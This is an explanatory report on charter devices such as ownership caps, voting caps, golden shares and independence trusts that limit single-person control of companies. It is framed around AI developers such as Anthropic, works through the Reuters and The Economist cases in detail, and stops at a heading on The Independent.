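# Ownership caps and golden shares to prevent single-person control of AI

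## How one person gains control of a company, and the clauses meant to prevent it

A company's charter (in Britain, its articles of association) is its founding legal document. It sets out the classes of shares and the rights of each class, and changing it takes whatever votes the charter or the law requires. For decades newspapers, news agencies and privatised industries have written clauses into their charters to keep any one person from taking control. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now face the same question, because founders control several of them and because some writers argue that one-person control is more dangerous in AI than in other industries. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes its five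 classes of stock. One class is a single share that the seven co-founders hold together, with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Another is a single share that lets a trust elect most of the directors. Unequal votes are no longer rare. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

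### From shares to management

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who either run the company or choose the people who do. In Delaware, where many of the largest American companies incorporate, the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* gives each share one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect directors by plurality, so the candidates with the most votes among the shares present at the meeting win, even without a majority. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* puts the board in charge of the company's business, and the board normally appoints the chief executive.

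The votes also matter between elections, because holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director at any time, with or without cause. If the board's terms are staggered, they need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors cannot remove one another, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. But even a majority owner has to go through the board. A Delaware court struck down one majority holder's attempt to name the company's officers directly, in a case summarised in Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015).

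One person controls a company when they can choose its directors or dictate its main decisions. There are four common ways to gain this control.

### Four routes to control

The simplest way for one person to gain control of a company is to buy more than half of the votes. After that, the law professor Petrucci writes in *The Contractual Limits of Control*, a shareholder vote is "all but a formality".

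A founder who has sold most of the company can keep control by holding super-voting shares, which carry many votes each, typically ten. If everyone else's shares carry one vote, a founder who holds all the ten-vote shares needs just over one-eleventh of the company's shares for a majority of the votes. Non-voting stock can make the required stake even smaller. When the carmaker Dodge Brothers went public in 1925, it sold about $130 million of non-voting stock to the public and about $2.25 million of voting stock to an investment bank, which controlled the company while owning 1.7% of it. Control can also outlast a person's ability to use it. Public investors owned 90% of the media company Viacom, yet Sumner Redstone kept control even after he had reportedly become unable to speak coherently. Once insiders hold most of the votes, super-voting shares make a hostile takeover impossible, but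 they also keep the insiders in charge for good unless the charter sets an end date.

Someone with a smaller stake can gain control by leading a group of holders who cooperate, which lawyers call acting in concert. Delaware law recognises a "control group" when an agreement, arrangement or understanding gives two or more holders the combined power of a controlling shareholder. Insiders can also get control by contract with the company. Petrucci reports that nearly a third of companies that went public over the past twenty years gave insiders control rights this way, such as the right to name directors or to veto a sale. In 2024 a Delaware court invalidated a contract through which the investment bank Moelis & Company had in effect handed the board's powers to its founder, Ken Moelis. The state then changed its law, effective August 1, 2024, to permit such contracts unless they conflict with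 the charter. A limit on single-person control therefore prevails over a private agreement if it is in the charter, but may not if it is written elsewhere.

A chief executive can dominate the board without owning much of the company. The European Commission's *Report on the Proportionality Principle in the European Union* (2007) notes in its review of the economic literature that small, scattered shareholders have little reason to monitor managers or even to vote. If the chief executive's allies fill the board and nominate their own successors, nobody is well placed to object. Under Delaware law, a person with a third of the votes counts as a controlling shareholder if that stake, together with authority over management, gives power equivalent to a majority.

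### What each clause closes

Six devices recur in the charters and defence plans of companies that have tried to block these routes.

| Device | What it is | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership cap | No holder may own more than a set percentage of the shares | Buying a majority | Super-voting shares; a dominant chief executive; allies, unless the cap counts them as one holder |
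| Voting cap | No holder may cast more than a set percentage of the votes, however many shares they own | Buying a majority; super-voting shares, if the cap applies to them | A dominant chief executive; allies, unless the cap counts them as one holder |
| Golden share | A special share, usually a single one with no claim on profits, that can veto named decisions or outvote all other shares on them | Whatever the list of decisions covers, often a takeover or a charter change | Everything missing from the list |
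| Independence trust | A trust or foundation that holds shares or special rights in order to protect the company's purpose | Every route that runs through electing directors, if the trust chooses most of them | Capture of the trust itself |
| Class vote | A separate vote by the holders of one class of shares, without whose consent a change affecting that class fails | A controller's attempt to rewrite the charter at that class's expense | Control under the charter as it stands |
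| Poison pill | A plan adopted by a board that makes a hostile buyer's stake shrink once it passes a set threshold | Buying a majority against the board's wishes | A buyer whom the board favours; a dominant chief executive |

A seventh term, "public benefit corporation", often appears beside these. It means a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of those affected, and a stated public purpose. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is set to become the most valuable company of this type. The status closes none of the four routes, because it changes what directors must weigh but does not change who picks them.

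Governments made the term "golden share" famous in the privatisations of the 1980s and 1990s, when they sold companies but kept one share with special powers, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism* (2026), a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute. The European Commission's study uses the term only for government-held shares and calls the private version a priority share, but common usage covers both.

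An ownership cap limits how much of a company one holder can own, so a buyer who reaches it has to stop buying. A voting cap lets the buyer keep acquiring shares and collecting dividends but limits the votes they can cast. Only the voting cap limits the power of super-voting shares. Under a 15% ownership cap, a founder could own 10% of the company in ten-vote shares and still cast 100 of every 190 votes if all other shares carried one vote each.

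Both caps make takeovers virtually impossible by preventing anyone from building a large stake, but they also remove the one kind of shareholder with both the motive and the votes to discipline a chief executive. The European Commission's study makes this point from theory, and some evidence supports it. American research on changes in takeover law consistently finds that productivity falls when managers are protected from takeovers. A company that adopts only a cap may therefore reduce the risk that an owner will dominate it while increasing the risk that a manager will.

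Investors dislike these devices too. Of the 445 institutions the study surveyed, 80% said they would expect a discount on the shares of a company that used them or similar ones, and most of those who named a figure put it between 10% and 30%. But the same study found the evidence for an actual discount in share prices "tenuous".

### The arithmetic of a voting cap

A shareholder subject to a 20% voting cap can still have more than 20% of the votes cast. Suppose a company has 100 shares with one vote each, and one holder owns 45 of them but can cast only 20 votes under the cap. If the company excludes the holder's other 25 votes from the total and every other shareholder votes, the holder has 20 votes out of 75, or 26.7%. But full turnout is unusual. If only 60% of the other 55 shares vote, they cast 33 votes, and the holder has 20 out of 53, or 37.7%.

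| Turnout among the other 55 shares | Holder's share of votes cast, no cap | Holder's share of votes cast, 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45 of 100 (45.0%) | 20 of 75 (26.7%) |
| 60% | 45 of 78 (57.7%) | 20 of 53 (37.7%) |
| 36% | 45 of 64.8 (69.4%) | 20 of 39.8 (50.3%) |

In the middle row, the cap takes away a majority that the holder would otherwise have, but it fails in the last row. With these numbers, the holder regains a majority when the others cast fewer than 20 votes, which happens when their turnout falls below about 36%. The holder may not even need a majority. In a plurality election at 60% turnout, the holder's 20 votes beat two rival slates that split the remaining 33 votes 17 to 16.

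The wording of a cap can prevent most of this. The European Commission's study distinguishes caps based on all outstanding votes, as in the example, from caps based on the votes cast at the meeting. A 20% cap based on votes cast would let the holder cast only about 8 votes against the others' 33, keeping the holder at 20% of the votes cast whatever the turnout.

How the cap treats allies matters just as much. Suppose a friend of the holder owns 10 shares, and 60% of the remaining 45 shares are voted. The holder's capped 20 votes and the friend's 10 make 30 of the 57 votes cast, a 52.6% majority. If the charter treats people acting in concert as one holder, the two together cast 20 of 47 votes, or 42.6%. Without such a rule, the holder would not need a friend, because they could put 15 shares in each of three companies and vote all 45.

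### Who can change or waive a clause

The protection a charter clause offers depends on how hard it is to remove. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* requires the board to propose an amendment first and a majority of all outstanding votes to then approve it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If the change would harm the rights of one class of shares, that class also votes separately and can defeat it. If the charter requires a larger majority for some action, only that same larger majority can repeal the requirement. Without such a threshold, the board and a bare majority can delete an ownership cap from the charter at a single meeting.

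Petrucci surveyed 325 charters of companies with unequal voting shares and found that about two-thirds require the separate consent of the low-vote class in listed circumstances, most often for amending the charter or issuing more high-vote stock. Most also require a supermajority for certain decisions. A two-thirds threshold restrains a controller with 55% of the votes but not one with 67%. It can also work against its purpose by letting anyone with slightly more than a third of the votes block the repeal of their own privileges.

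A voting cap is easier to adopt early, while a company has few owners, than to add later. According to the European Commission's study, introducing a cap in 2007 required a two-thirds majority in France, three-quarters in Britain, nine-tenths in Denmark and unanimity in Finland.

Companies can also get around rules on amending their charters. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti of the Delaware Court of Chancery heard a dispute over a company whose board wanted to turn it into a Nevada corporation. The statute required a simple majority, which the chief executive, who controlled about 49% of the votes, was "almost certain" to deliver. Opponents argued that the move needed two-thirds, because the charter required that share to amend any of its provisions. Naming conversions and mergers alongside amendments would help protect such a clause. Sometimes the law removes the obstacle, as in France, which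 automatically suspends voting caps after a successful takeover offer.

Other clauses can be waived, which means that someone with discretion over a clause decides not to enforce it in a particular case, without changing its text. The owner of a golden share can consent to a takeover, trustees can approve a buyer, and a board can withdraw its poison pill. Discretion lets a company accept a rescue that the drafters did not foresee, but it also gives a determined buyer someone to persuade. Clauses can also expire. *Shareholder rights* (Londero, 2025) describes time limits and periodic renewal votes, which several countries apply to shares with extra votes.

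### Three questions for every case

Three questions follow for any company that has tried to prevent single-person control:

1. What did the clause forbid? It might have limited shares, votes or particular decisions, and it might or might not have counted allies together.
2. Who could lift it? The answer might be a majority of shareholders, a class of them, a guardian, a legislature, or simply the calendar.
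3. What happened when a buyer or a financial crisis tested it?

After Britain privatised its regional electricity companies, golden shares barred any holder from casting more than 15% of the votes. Within two years of the golden shares expiring, buyers had acquired eleven of the twelve companies, according to ECGI, and paid shareholders substantial premiums. The speed of these takeovers suggests that the cap had been deterring buyers. It is harder to say whether ministers would have enforced it against a bidder who challenged it.

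## Reuters: a 15% ownership cap and a founders share

Reuters, a London news agency that also sold financial data to banks and traders, wrote an ownership cap and a golden share into its articles of association when it listed on the stock market in 1984. In 2008, the trustees responsible for upholding those clauses consented to one family taking 53% of the business.

### From the 1941 agreement to the 1984 listing

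In 1941 Reuters adopted the Trust Principles in agreement with its owners, two associations of British newspapers called the Newspaper Proprietors Association and the Press Association. According to Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles*, these obliged Reuters and its staff to act with integrity, independence and freedom from bias. One principle is that Reuters shall never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction". In 2007 this came into conflict with another principle, that the company must spare no effort to develop its services and keep its leading position in news and information.

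A listing would let anyone buy shares, so the owners needed something stronger than an agreement among themselves. In 1984 they set up Reuters Founders Share Company to hold one special share in Reuters. The new company's *Memorandum of Association* makes it a company limited by guarantee, which has members and no shareholders, so a bidder cannot buy it. Its directors, known as trustees, are also its members. They promised in a deed with Reuters and the English, Australian and New Zealand press associations to uphold the principles.

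Thomson and Reuters' *Recommended Transaction*, announced in May 2007, gives the fullest plain account of the ownership cap and the founders share, which the companies were about to change. The cap barred anyone from having an interest in 15% or more of the shares. If someone reached 15%, the Reuters board had to order them to sell down and had to suspend their votes until they did.

The founders share was the backstop, and it worked in two ways:

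- **Changes to the protected articles.** The trustees could defeat any resolution to alter the articles that dealt with the Trust Principles. This power was permanent and did not depend on a takeover.
- **A bid for control.** If the trustees believed that someone, together with any associates, had obtained or was seeking 30% of the votes, they could cast as many votes as they needed to pass or defeat any resolution at all.

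Reuters had about 1.4 billion ordinary shares at the end of 2007. Changing a British company's articles takes three-quarters of the votes cast. If every ordinary share had been voted in favour of deleting a protected article, the trustees' single £1 share would have carried about 467 million votes, just over a quarter of the total and enough to block the change. If the trustees had wanted to pass an ordinary resolution that every other shareholder opposed, their share would have carried slightly more than 1.4 billion votes.

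The cap seems to have worked against the first buyer to exceed it. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a former Danish foreign minister who became chairman of the trustees in 2013, described the case that year in *Principles and power*, an interview on The Baron, a website edited by a former Reuters journalist. He said that around the time of the listing, Rupert Murdoch, the newspaper owner and a Reuters board member, built a stake above 15%. The trustees advised him to sell, warning that they would otherwise sell the shares for him, and he sold. Ellemann-Jensen heard this from his predecessor and gave his account nearly thirty years after the event. He also got a detail slightly wrong, since the Reuters board had the duty to order a sale, but the outcome is what the articles prescribed.

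### Who chooses the trustees

A golden share's independence depends on the people who hold it. Thomson Reuters' *Form 20-F*, the annual report for 2007, summarises the 1984 deed as the parties restated it in 2008. A nominating committee selects the trustees, and each of the three press associations appoints one member of the committee. An association loses that right if it changes hands or becomes insolvent. Every new trustee signs an undertaking to use their votes to see that the company generally observes the principles, and to admit other trustees whom the committee has properly nominated.

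Thomson Reuters now describes a larger, more inward-looking committee. It includes the chairman and deputy chairman of the trustees, three other trustees appointed by the chairman, and two people the chairman appoints after consulting the European Court of Human Rights. Press associations still have a say, and the Thomson Reuters board has two representatives. There must be between 14 and 18 trustees, who must leave after 15 years. When it announced Stephen Toope as the new chairman, the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company (2026) also named Emma Cowdroy as a trustee. She runs the Australian Associated Press, one of the associations that signed the deed.

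The trustees largely choose their own successors, which makes it hard for an outsider to gain control of them. They are more vulnerable to the company itself, because it helps choose them and the deed requires it to fund their work.

### The Thomson bid

On 4 May 2007 Reuters announced that it had received a takeover approach. The bidder was the Thomson Corporation of Canada, about 70% of which was controlled by Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company. Eleven days later the boards agreed terms that valued Reuters at about £8.7 billion, which the companies calculated was a premium of about 43% over the last share price before the news. Woodbridge would own about 53% of the combined business, more than three times the 15% cap.

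The trustees could have stopped the deal. Woodbridge was seeking more than 30% of the votes, which allowed them to use the founders share to defeat the shareholder resolutions the deal required. They approved it on the day the boards announced the terms, and the Associated Press called their approval "a crucial first step".

They kept the cap and exempted the buyer. The new articles let the Founders Share Company designate, at its sole discretion, an "Approved Person" who is exempt from the limits. It irrevocably gave Woodbridge that status for as long as members of the Thomson family control Woodbridge. In the restated deed, the parties also acknowledged that an Approved Person's shareholding complies with the Trust Principles, including the one that forbids control by any one interest.

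The trustees published only brief reasons at the time. Pehr Gyllenhammar, the Swedish businessman who then chaired them, said in a statement quoted in Thomson and Reuters' announcement that the merger would underpin "the strength, integrity and sustainability of Reuters". In another statement, quoted in Newswatch's *Reuters trustees say sale won’t hurt journalism* (2007), he said the commitments from Thomson and Woodbridge would protect the principles. He did not explain in either statement how a 53% owner could be consistent with the principle against control by one interest.

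Ellemann-Jensen, who was a trustee in 2007, gave a fuller answer in the 2013 interview. He said Reuters was failing a different principle because it no longer had the resources to maintain its leading position. He remembered the French Impressionist paintings disappearing from the boardroom between meetings, and Reuters then giving up its Fleet Street headquarters. He thought the trustees could have refused, but that Reuters would then have continued "down the drain".

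That argument has some merit. The merger put the combined company slightly ahead of Bloomberg, its main rival, in the market for financial data. But Reuters was declaring a dividend of 12p a share and had attracted an £8.7 billion bid, so it was not close to collapse. David Ure, a former executive director of Reuters, objected to Ellemann-Jensen's account in a letter reported in The Baron's *Trust Principles chief* (2013). He thought the sale may well have been right and may have averted worse outcomes, but denied that it was a fire sale. If he is correct, the trustees had more room to refuse or bargain than Ellemann-Jensen implied.

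### The objections in 2007

Unions in Britain, the United States and Canada wrote to the trustees the day before the deal. According to Press Gazette's *Union concern over Thomson-Reuters merger* (2007), they asked the trustees to examine closely whether the deal would compromise the agency's independence, citing the 15% limit and the principle against a single controlling interest. They also asked why anyone would respect the remaining principles if the trustees set the ownership principle aside for the Thomson family.

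The unions' tone hardened after the announcement. In Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007), an official of the National Union of Journalists called the safeguards "worthless". The Canadian Media Guild's *Joint union statement to members at Reuters* complained that the trustees had not answered the letter's questions and said the unions were seeking a meeting with the trustees' chairman. The unions also had reason to oppose the merger because the companies had promised annual savings of more than $500 million and expected job cuts, but their point about precedent does not depend on that. Years later, a young journalist in Beijing asked Ellemann-Jensen how staff could know that trustees who had broken the principle once would not do it again. He called it "a damned good question".

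### What the trustees obtained

In return for the exemption, Woodbridge signed a contract with the Founders Share Company, and the merged group changed its own articles. At the time the group had two parent companies, one Canadian and one British, and the trustees received a founders share in each. The terms were much more detailed than the public statements:

- Woodbridge must vote its shares consistently with the Trust Principles, and must tell the trustees how it intends to vote at least ten days before a shareholders' meeting.
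- If the trustees object and the two sides cannot agree, a panel of three arbitrators makes a binding decision. Until then Woodbridge must do what it can to keep the disputed matter off the agenda.
- Woodbridge needs the trustees' consent to sell shares to anyone whom the sale would take over the cap, or to buy so many shares that the company loses a stock exchange listing.
- Woodbridge must have a shareholders' meeting called whenever the trustees ask for one.
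- The company must consult the trustees before it appoints or removes the editor-in-chief.
- The principles now cover the whole merged group, including Thomson's legal, tax and scientific businesses.

The 15% cap stayed in force for everybody else, and it counts people who act together as one holder. The Canadian company's articles enforce it by diluting the offender's votes. When a holder exceeds the cap, the founders share casts 100 votes for every vote the other shareholders cast, in the same direction as theirs. If a buyer holds 20% of the company and everyone votes, the other holders, including Woodbridge with 53%, cast 80 of every 100 ordinary votes. The founders share adds 8,000, which leaves the buyer with 20 votes out of 8,100, or about 0.25%. Even if only a tenth of the other shares vote, the buyer has only about 2.4%.

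This arrangement is stronger than a simple voting cap, under which a capped holder can regain a majority when others don't vote. But it also multiplies Woodbridge's votes. In the example, Woodbridge's share of the vote rises from 53% to about 66%, so a clause meant to stop any single owner from gaining control now helps entrench Woodbridge, which is exempt from it.

### What the founders share can do now

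The trustees gave up most of their power to outvote everyone else. If someone other than Woodbridge reaches or seeks 30% and the trustees judge the swamping rule insufficient, they can still serve notice, but the number of votes they then receive depends on how much Woodbridge owns.

| Woodbridge's share of all votes | Votes the founders share carries against a rival seeking 30% |
|---|---|
| 35% or less | Enough to pass or defeat any resolution, as before 2008 |
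| More than 35%, but less than the resolution needs to pass | Whichever is larger: one more than the rival's votes, or enough to make a majority together with Woodbridge's |
| At least what the resolution needs to pass, with Woodbridge voting as agreed | None |

Woodbridge had about 53% at closing on 17 April 2008, and by October 2013 its stake was 55%, according to The Baron. That puts the founders share in the bottom row for ordinary resolutions. The trustees also cannot serve notice over anything Woodbridge does on its own, because the rule exempts Approved Persons. If the family used its majority to elect directors who neglected the principles, the trustees could go to arbitration but could not outvote it.

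The trustees' remaining powers are vetoes. Without their written consent, the company cannot wind itself up, merge with an outside company, or amend the articles that protect the founders share. Thomson Reuters says it also needs their consent to sell the Reuters news business or enter into any other material transaction involving it. The legal structure has changed since 2008, and this may now be the trustees' most valuable right. When The Baron asked Ellemann-Jensen in 2013 what would happen if the family tried to sell the newsroom, he was more tentative, saying his "guess" was that the trustees would use the founders share to prevent it.

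The trustees appear never to have used the share to outvote other shareholders. Ure compared its powers to nuclear weapons, which are best left unused, and thought this had "probably always been the case". Murdoch's sale suggests that the powers can deter even when unused. But a buyer can avoid a vote by negotiating with the trustees, as Thomson did, in which case the protection depends on their judgement.

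### Disputes since the merger

In 2009 Thomson Reuters decided to fold its British parent company into the Canadian one, which meant cancelling one of the two founders shares. Michael Reupke, a former editor-in-chief, warned that the share was the only tool the trustees had. David Schlesinger, then editor-in-chief, replied in The Baron's *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009) that the share in the Canadian company would survive. The articles already allowed the cancellation only if the trustees were satisfied that their rights would be substantially preserved, and the trustees supported the change.

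The trustees have found editorial complaints harder to handle. In 2013 they were still debating whether Breakingviews, the company's opinion service, was compatible with freedom from bias. Ellemann-Jensen insisted that year that they were not a court or an ombudsman, and in The Baron's *Trust Principles alive and well and kicking* (2014) he repeated that they do not judge complaints. Their formal duty is to ensure compliance "to the extent possible", which he cheerfully called "a cover my arse clause".

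The sharpest dispute came after Thomson Reuters separated the most profitable part of its data terminals business into Refinitiv, a company it no longer wholly ran. Refinitiv then censored Reuters stories about China. The Baron's *Trustees finally find a voice* (2019) reported that the trustees were "incensed", but pointed out that they had apparently accepted the separation quietly, and accused them of having "waved through" the Thomson takeover too. The Baron speaks for many former Reuters staff and is not neutral. But the episode showed a limit of the founders share, which carries votes at Thomson Reuters and not at Refinitiv, a different company.

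### A committed owner or a failed cap

On one view, the trustees made a good trade. They gave up a cap that might have left Reuters small and vulnerable, and in return got an owner with a long-term outlook that had bound itself by contract to respect the agency's independence. They also got more than the cap alone could have secured. Reuters shareholders, who were offered a 43% premium, had to approve the takeover by three-quarters of the shares voted, the same majority that could have deleted an ordinary cap from the articles. Without a founders share, they could have removed the cap and taken the money, and Thomson would have had no need to make any promises.

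The critics reply that the cap existed to prevent this kind of takeover. The trustees waived the 15% limit for the first friendly bid and endorsed that bid within two weeks of its becoming public, although they may have been considering it privately for longer. They had leverage only before they granted the exemption. It is irrevocable while the family controls Woodbridge, so the trustees cannot withdraw it even if Woodbridge breaks its promises.

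The critics are right about the cap, at least as a barrier to control by one interest. The founders share is easier to defend. It turned a vote that the buyer would probably have won anyway into a negotiation, and it left the trustees with vetoes that still bind the buyer. The exemption also does not prevent control by a single person, because it covers the Thomson family as a whole and does not require power within the family to stay divided. If one heir gained control of Woodbridge, that person would control Thomson Reuters, and the trustees would have no right to revoke the exemption.

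## The Economist: a voting cap and trustees with a veto

In 2015, half of the company that publishes The Economist came up for sale. The Economist's trustees approved a friendly buyer on the condition that shareholders adopt a new rule that no holder may cast more than 20% of the votes. The Reuters trustees, by contrast, had exempted a friendly buyer from their ownership cap. An older, less well-known clause probably does more than the voting cap to prevent single-person control, because it requires the trustees' consent before anyone can buy the shares that elect the directors.

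### Four classes of shares

The Economist's *A new chapter* (2015), an editorial about the sale, traces the arrangement to 1928, since when the Financial Times had held a "non-controlling" half of the company. Pearson, a British publishing group, later came to own the Financial Times and with it the stake. The Economist Group's *Annual report 2016* (2016) sets out the classes of shares:

| Class | Number | Holders in 2016 | Directors elected | Who must approve a transfer |
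|---|---|---|---|---|
| A special | 1,260,000 | 103 holders | 7 of 13 | Trustees |
| B special | 1,260,000 | Exor (Pearson until 2015) | 6 of 13 | Trustees |
| Ordinary | 22,680,000 | Exor, families, current and former staff, and the company itself | None | Board |
| Trust | 100 | The trustees | None | Not applicable |

Nine in ten of The Economist's shares are ordinary shares, whose holders elect no directors. Holders of the A shares, who include members of the Cadbury, Rothschild and Schroder families, elect a majority of the board.

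The four trustees hold shares that pay no dividend. The Economist Group's *Annual report and accounts 2021* (2021) lists the decisions that need their approval: the appointment of the editor and of the chairman, any transfer of A or B shares, and any change to the fundamental provisions of the articles. When a trustee leaves, the others choose the replacement, so a shareholder cannot appoint an ally. The trustees do not normally vote at shareholders' meetings, but the articles let them vote on some resolutions. In 2016 they had the right to vote on a plan to restructure the company's reserves, but told the company they did not object and would not use it.

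### How Pearson owned half without control

Pearson held every B share and half of the ordinary shares, a total of 12.6 million of the 25.2 million shares. Only its B shares gave it directors, and the six it got were one short of control of the board.

To choose that director, Pearson would have needed a majority of the A shares, which was 630,001 shares, or 2.5% of the company. At the price the B shares fetched in 2015, those A shares would have cost about £30 million, compared with the £469 million Pearson received for its own stake that year. A limit on total shareholdings would not have prevented the purchase, because Pearson could have sold ordinary shares to make room. The obstacles were the trustees' veto over transfers and any reluctance among the families to sell.

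Pearson's half of the shares would normally have let it block changes to the articles of association, which need three-quarters of the votes. But it seems to have been an undemanding owner. Rupert Pennant-Rea, The Economist Group's chairman at the time of the sale, called Pearson "always a supportive shareholder".

### The 2015 sale

In July 2015 Pearson agreed to sell the Financial Times to Nikkei, a Japanese media group, and was also negotiating the sale of its half of The Economist. The other owners were in talks to buy it but needed to raise cash, according to Fortune's *Pearson in talks to sell stake in The Economist* (2015). On 12 August Pearson (2015) announced a sale in three parts, for £469 million in all:

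| Shares sold | Buyer | Price | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million ordinary | Exor | £227.5 million | £36.11 |
| 1.26 million B special | Exor | £59.5 million | £47.22 |
| 5.04 million ordinary | The company itself | £182 million | £36.11 |

Exor is the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family, and its chief executive, John Elkann, had sat on The Economist's board since 2009. Exor paid about 31% more for each B share than for each ordinary share. The difference, £14 million in total, is a rough measure of what the right to choose six directors, and no more, was worth to Exor. The coming voting cap did not visibly depress the price of the ordinary shares, since Exor paid about a quarter more for them than the £29 at which the company had valued its shares that March.

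The company paid for its part of the deal partly by selling its headquarters in central London, but its net borrowings still rose from £17 million to £97 million over the financial year. It kept the shares it bought in treasury, where they carry no votes or dividends, so every other holder's percentage rose by a quarter. Exor said its stake would go from 4.7% to 43.4%. Without the buy-back, it would have reached only about 34.7%. The buy-back was intended to protect the company's independence, but it also brought the largest holder closer to a 50% stake. The company can reverse this by reselling the treasury shares. Exor's web page *The Economist* gives the lower figure, apparently because it counts the treasury shares.

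Shareholders approved two limits in September 2015. No holder, or group of holders acting in concert, may cast more than 20% of the total votes or hold shares carrying more than half of the dividend rights by value. The voting cap was new. The dividend limit built on an existing rule, since The Economist's website had said in 2014 that nobody could gain a majority shareholding.

The trustees could veto only the sale of the B shares, a tenth of what Pearson was selling, but that gave them enough leverage to insist on the new limits. They approved the deal unanimously on that condition. Exor did not resist, and Pennant-Rea praised its "willingness to cap its voting rights" in a statement reprinted in MercoPress's *The Economist group strengthens independence through share buy-back* (2015).

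The cap took away more than half of Exor's votes at general meetings but none of its six board seats, because the B shares elect directors as a separate class. Exor can also have more than 20% of the votes cast at those meetings, because the cap limits the Rothschild family too, which held 26.7% of the shares by 2021. For every 100 shares, Exor and the Rothschilds could each cast 20 votes, and everyone else could cast 30 in total. If all of them voted, Exor and the Rothschilds would each have about 29% of the votes cast, enough to block a change to the articles.

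### The sale of the Rothschild stake

Lynn Forester de Rothschild joined the board in 2002. The company lets any group with more than 15% of both the A shares and the ordinary shares propose two directors, whom holders of a majority of the A shares must then approve. Her family was the only holder that qualified, according to Press Gazette.

In October 2025 she put the family's whole stake up for sale, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported. Tani (2026), in *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable*, cites a person familiar with the process who said she had argued unsuccessfully for higher profit margins and larger dividends. If so, a holder with more than a quarter of the shares and the right to propose two directors could not change the company's financial policy. This should reassure people worried about a dominant owner more than those worried about a dominant chief executive.

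The family let its own January deadline pass. According to Tani, this raised questions about whether the price was too high and whether the trustees could agree on a suitable buyer. Axel Springer, a German publisher, had looked at the stake and concluded that the family and the paper wanted a passive investor. The sale also disrupted the search for a new editor. The board asked Zanny Minton Beddoes to stay for two more years, beyond the informal ten-year term. The foreign editor, whom many colleagues had expected to succeed her, left.

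In March 2026 Stephen Smith, a Canadian who made his fortune in mortgages, agreed to buy the stake, by then 26.9%. It carried 20% of the votes, and the sale needed approval from the four trustees and the board (Scottish Financial Review, *Canadian billionaire buys 27% stake in The Economist*, 2026). Smith and his family holding company completed the purchase on 23 April. In the announcement, he promised to be a long-term shareholder and to support the existing managers (Smith Financial, 2026).

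The parties did not disclose the price. The News' *Canadian billionaire buys 300m stake in The Economist* put it at about £300 million, while Scottish Financial Review reported roughly £402 million. If the company still holds its treasury shares, even the lower figure works out at about £55 a share, roughly 50% more than Exor paid for its ordinary shares.

Smith could buy the shares without a waiver of the voting cap, but the trustees had to consent to the transfer of the A shares. The announcement quoted only the buyer, the seller and the chairman. The trustees' reasons for accepting Smith, and any conditions they set, are not public.

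### Why the structure has lasted

The company has rarely needed an owner's money. The Economist Group's *2006 Annual report* (2006) shows that it had held net cash in recent years and that its operating profit rose from £9 million in 2002 to £28 million in 2006. From 2012 to 2016 its continuing businesses earned between £55 million and £64 million a year. Subscribers also help to finance the company by paying in advance, and in March 2016 it held £105 million for products and services it had not yet delivered. Profits have continued since, and *The Economist Group's Operating Profit Jumps 24% as Subscriptions Grow* (Katz, 2026) reported another increase in November 2026.

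The pandemic was the closest the structure has come to a financial test. In March 2020 the company had net debt of £86.2 million, excluding leases. Its banks relaxed their lending terms on condition that it paid no dividends. The company closed two loss-making businesses and sold its stake in FiscalNote, an American information company, for $72 million. A year later its net debt was £2.1 million. Shareholders went without dividends, but the company did not have to raise new capital from an investor who might have demanded changes to its articles.

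The company has also had cooperative shareholders. When Pearson decided to leave, it gave the company notice and then time to arrange the deal. Pennant-Rea wrote that "none of this would have been possible" had Pearson behaved differently. But the clauses help to explain why the shareholders are cooperative. Owning half the company brings only six of thirteen directors and a fifth of the votes, and the trustees can refuse the sale of the shares that matter most. These terms probably discourage anyone who wants to run The Economist, and investors who accept them are likely to be patient.

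Pearson's two sales in the summer of 2015 are the best evidence that the clauses mattered. Pearson owned the Financial Times outright and sold all of it to one buyer. To sell its half of The Economist, it needed the consent of the trustees and three-quarters of the shareholders, and the largest buyer had to accept a cap on its votes. The clauses therefore limited Pearson's choice of buyer, though the trustees have probably faced so little pressure because The Economist is profitable.

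### What remains untested

No hostile buyer has publicly tried to take over The Economist. Doing so would be hard because the company is private, the board must approve transfers of ordinary shares, and the trustees must approve transfers of all other shares. A buyer might find it easier to take control of a shareholder such as Exor, and so gain its six board seats without any B share changing hands. The company describes the trustees' veto as covering share transfers, and it is unclear whether they could stop a change of control at Exor.

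The rule on acting in concert is untested too, and it matters more now that two holders own about 70% of the shares. If Exor and Smith agreed to vote together, the cap should treat them as one holder with 20% of the votes. If nobody could prove they were cooperating, they could cast 40 of every 70 votes, a 57% majority. On the board, Exor's six directors and two proposed by Smith would hold eight of the thirteen seats, although the A shareholders could reject Smith's nominees. There is no sign of such an alliance, and it would give control to two investors rather than one person, unless one came to dominate the other.

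In both sales the company was profitable and the trustees were willing to approve the buyer. They have never had to decide whether to refuse an unsuitable buyer when the company was running out of cash. They could veto the sale, but they would have no money of their own to replace the buyer's.

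## The Independent, Le Monde and the St. Petersburg Times: independence when money is short

The Independent in London and Le Monde in Paris, unlike The Economist, ran short of cash and gave up the arrangements that had kept any one investor from taking control. The St. Petersburg Times in Florida faced a hostile shareholder in the same period and could afford to buy him out.

### The Independent: about thirty investors and a limit on each

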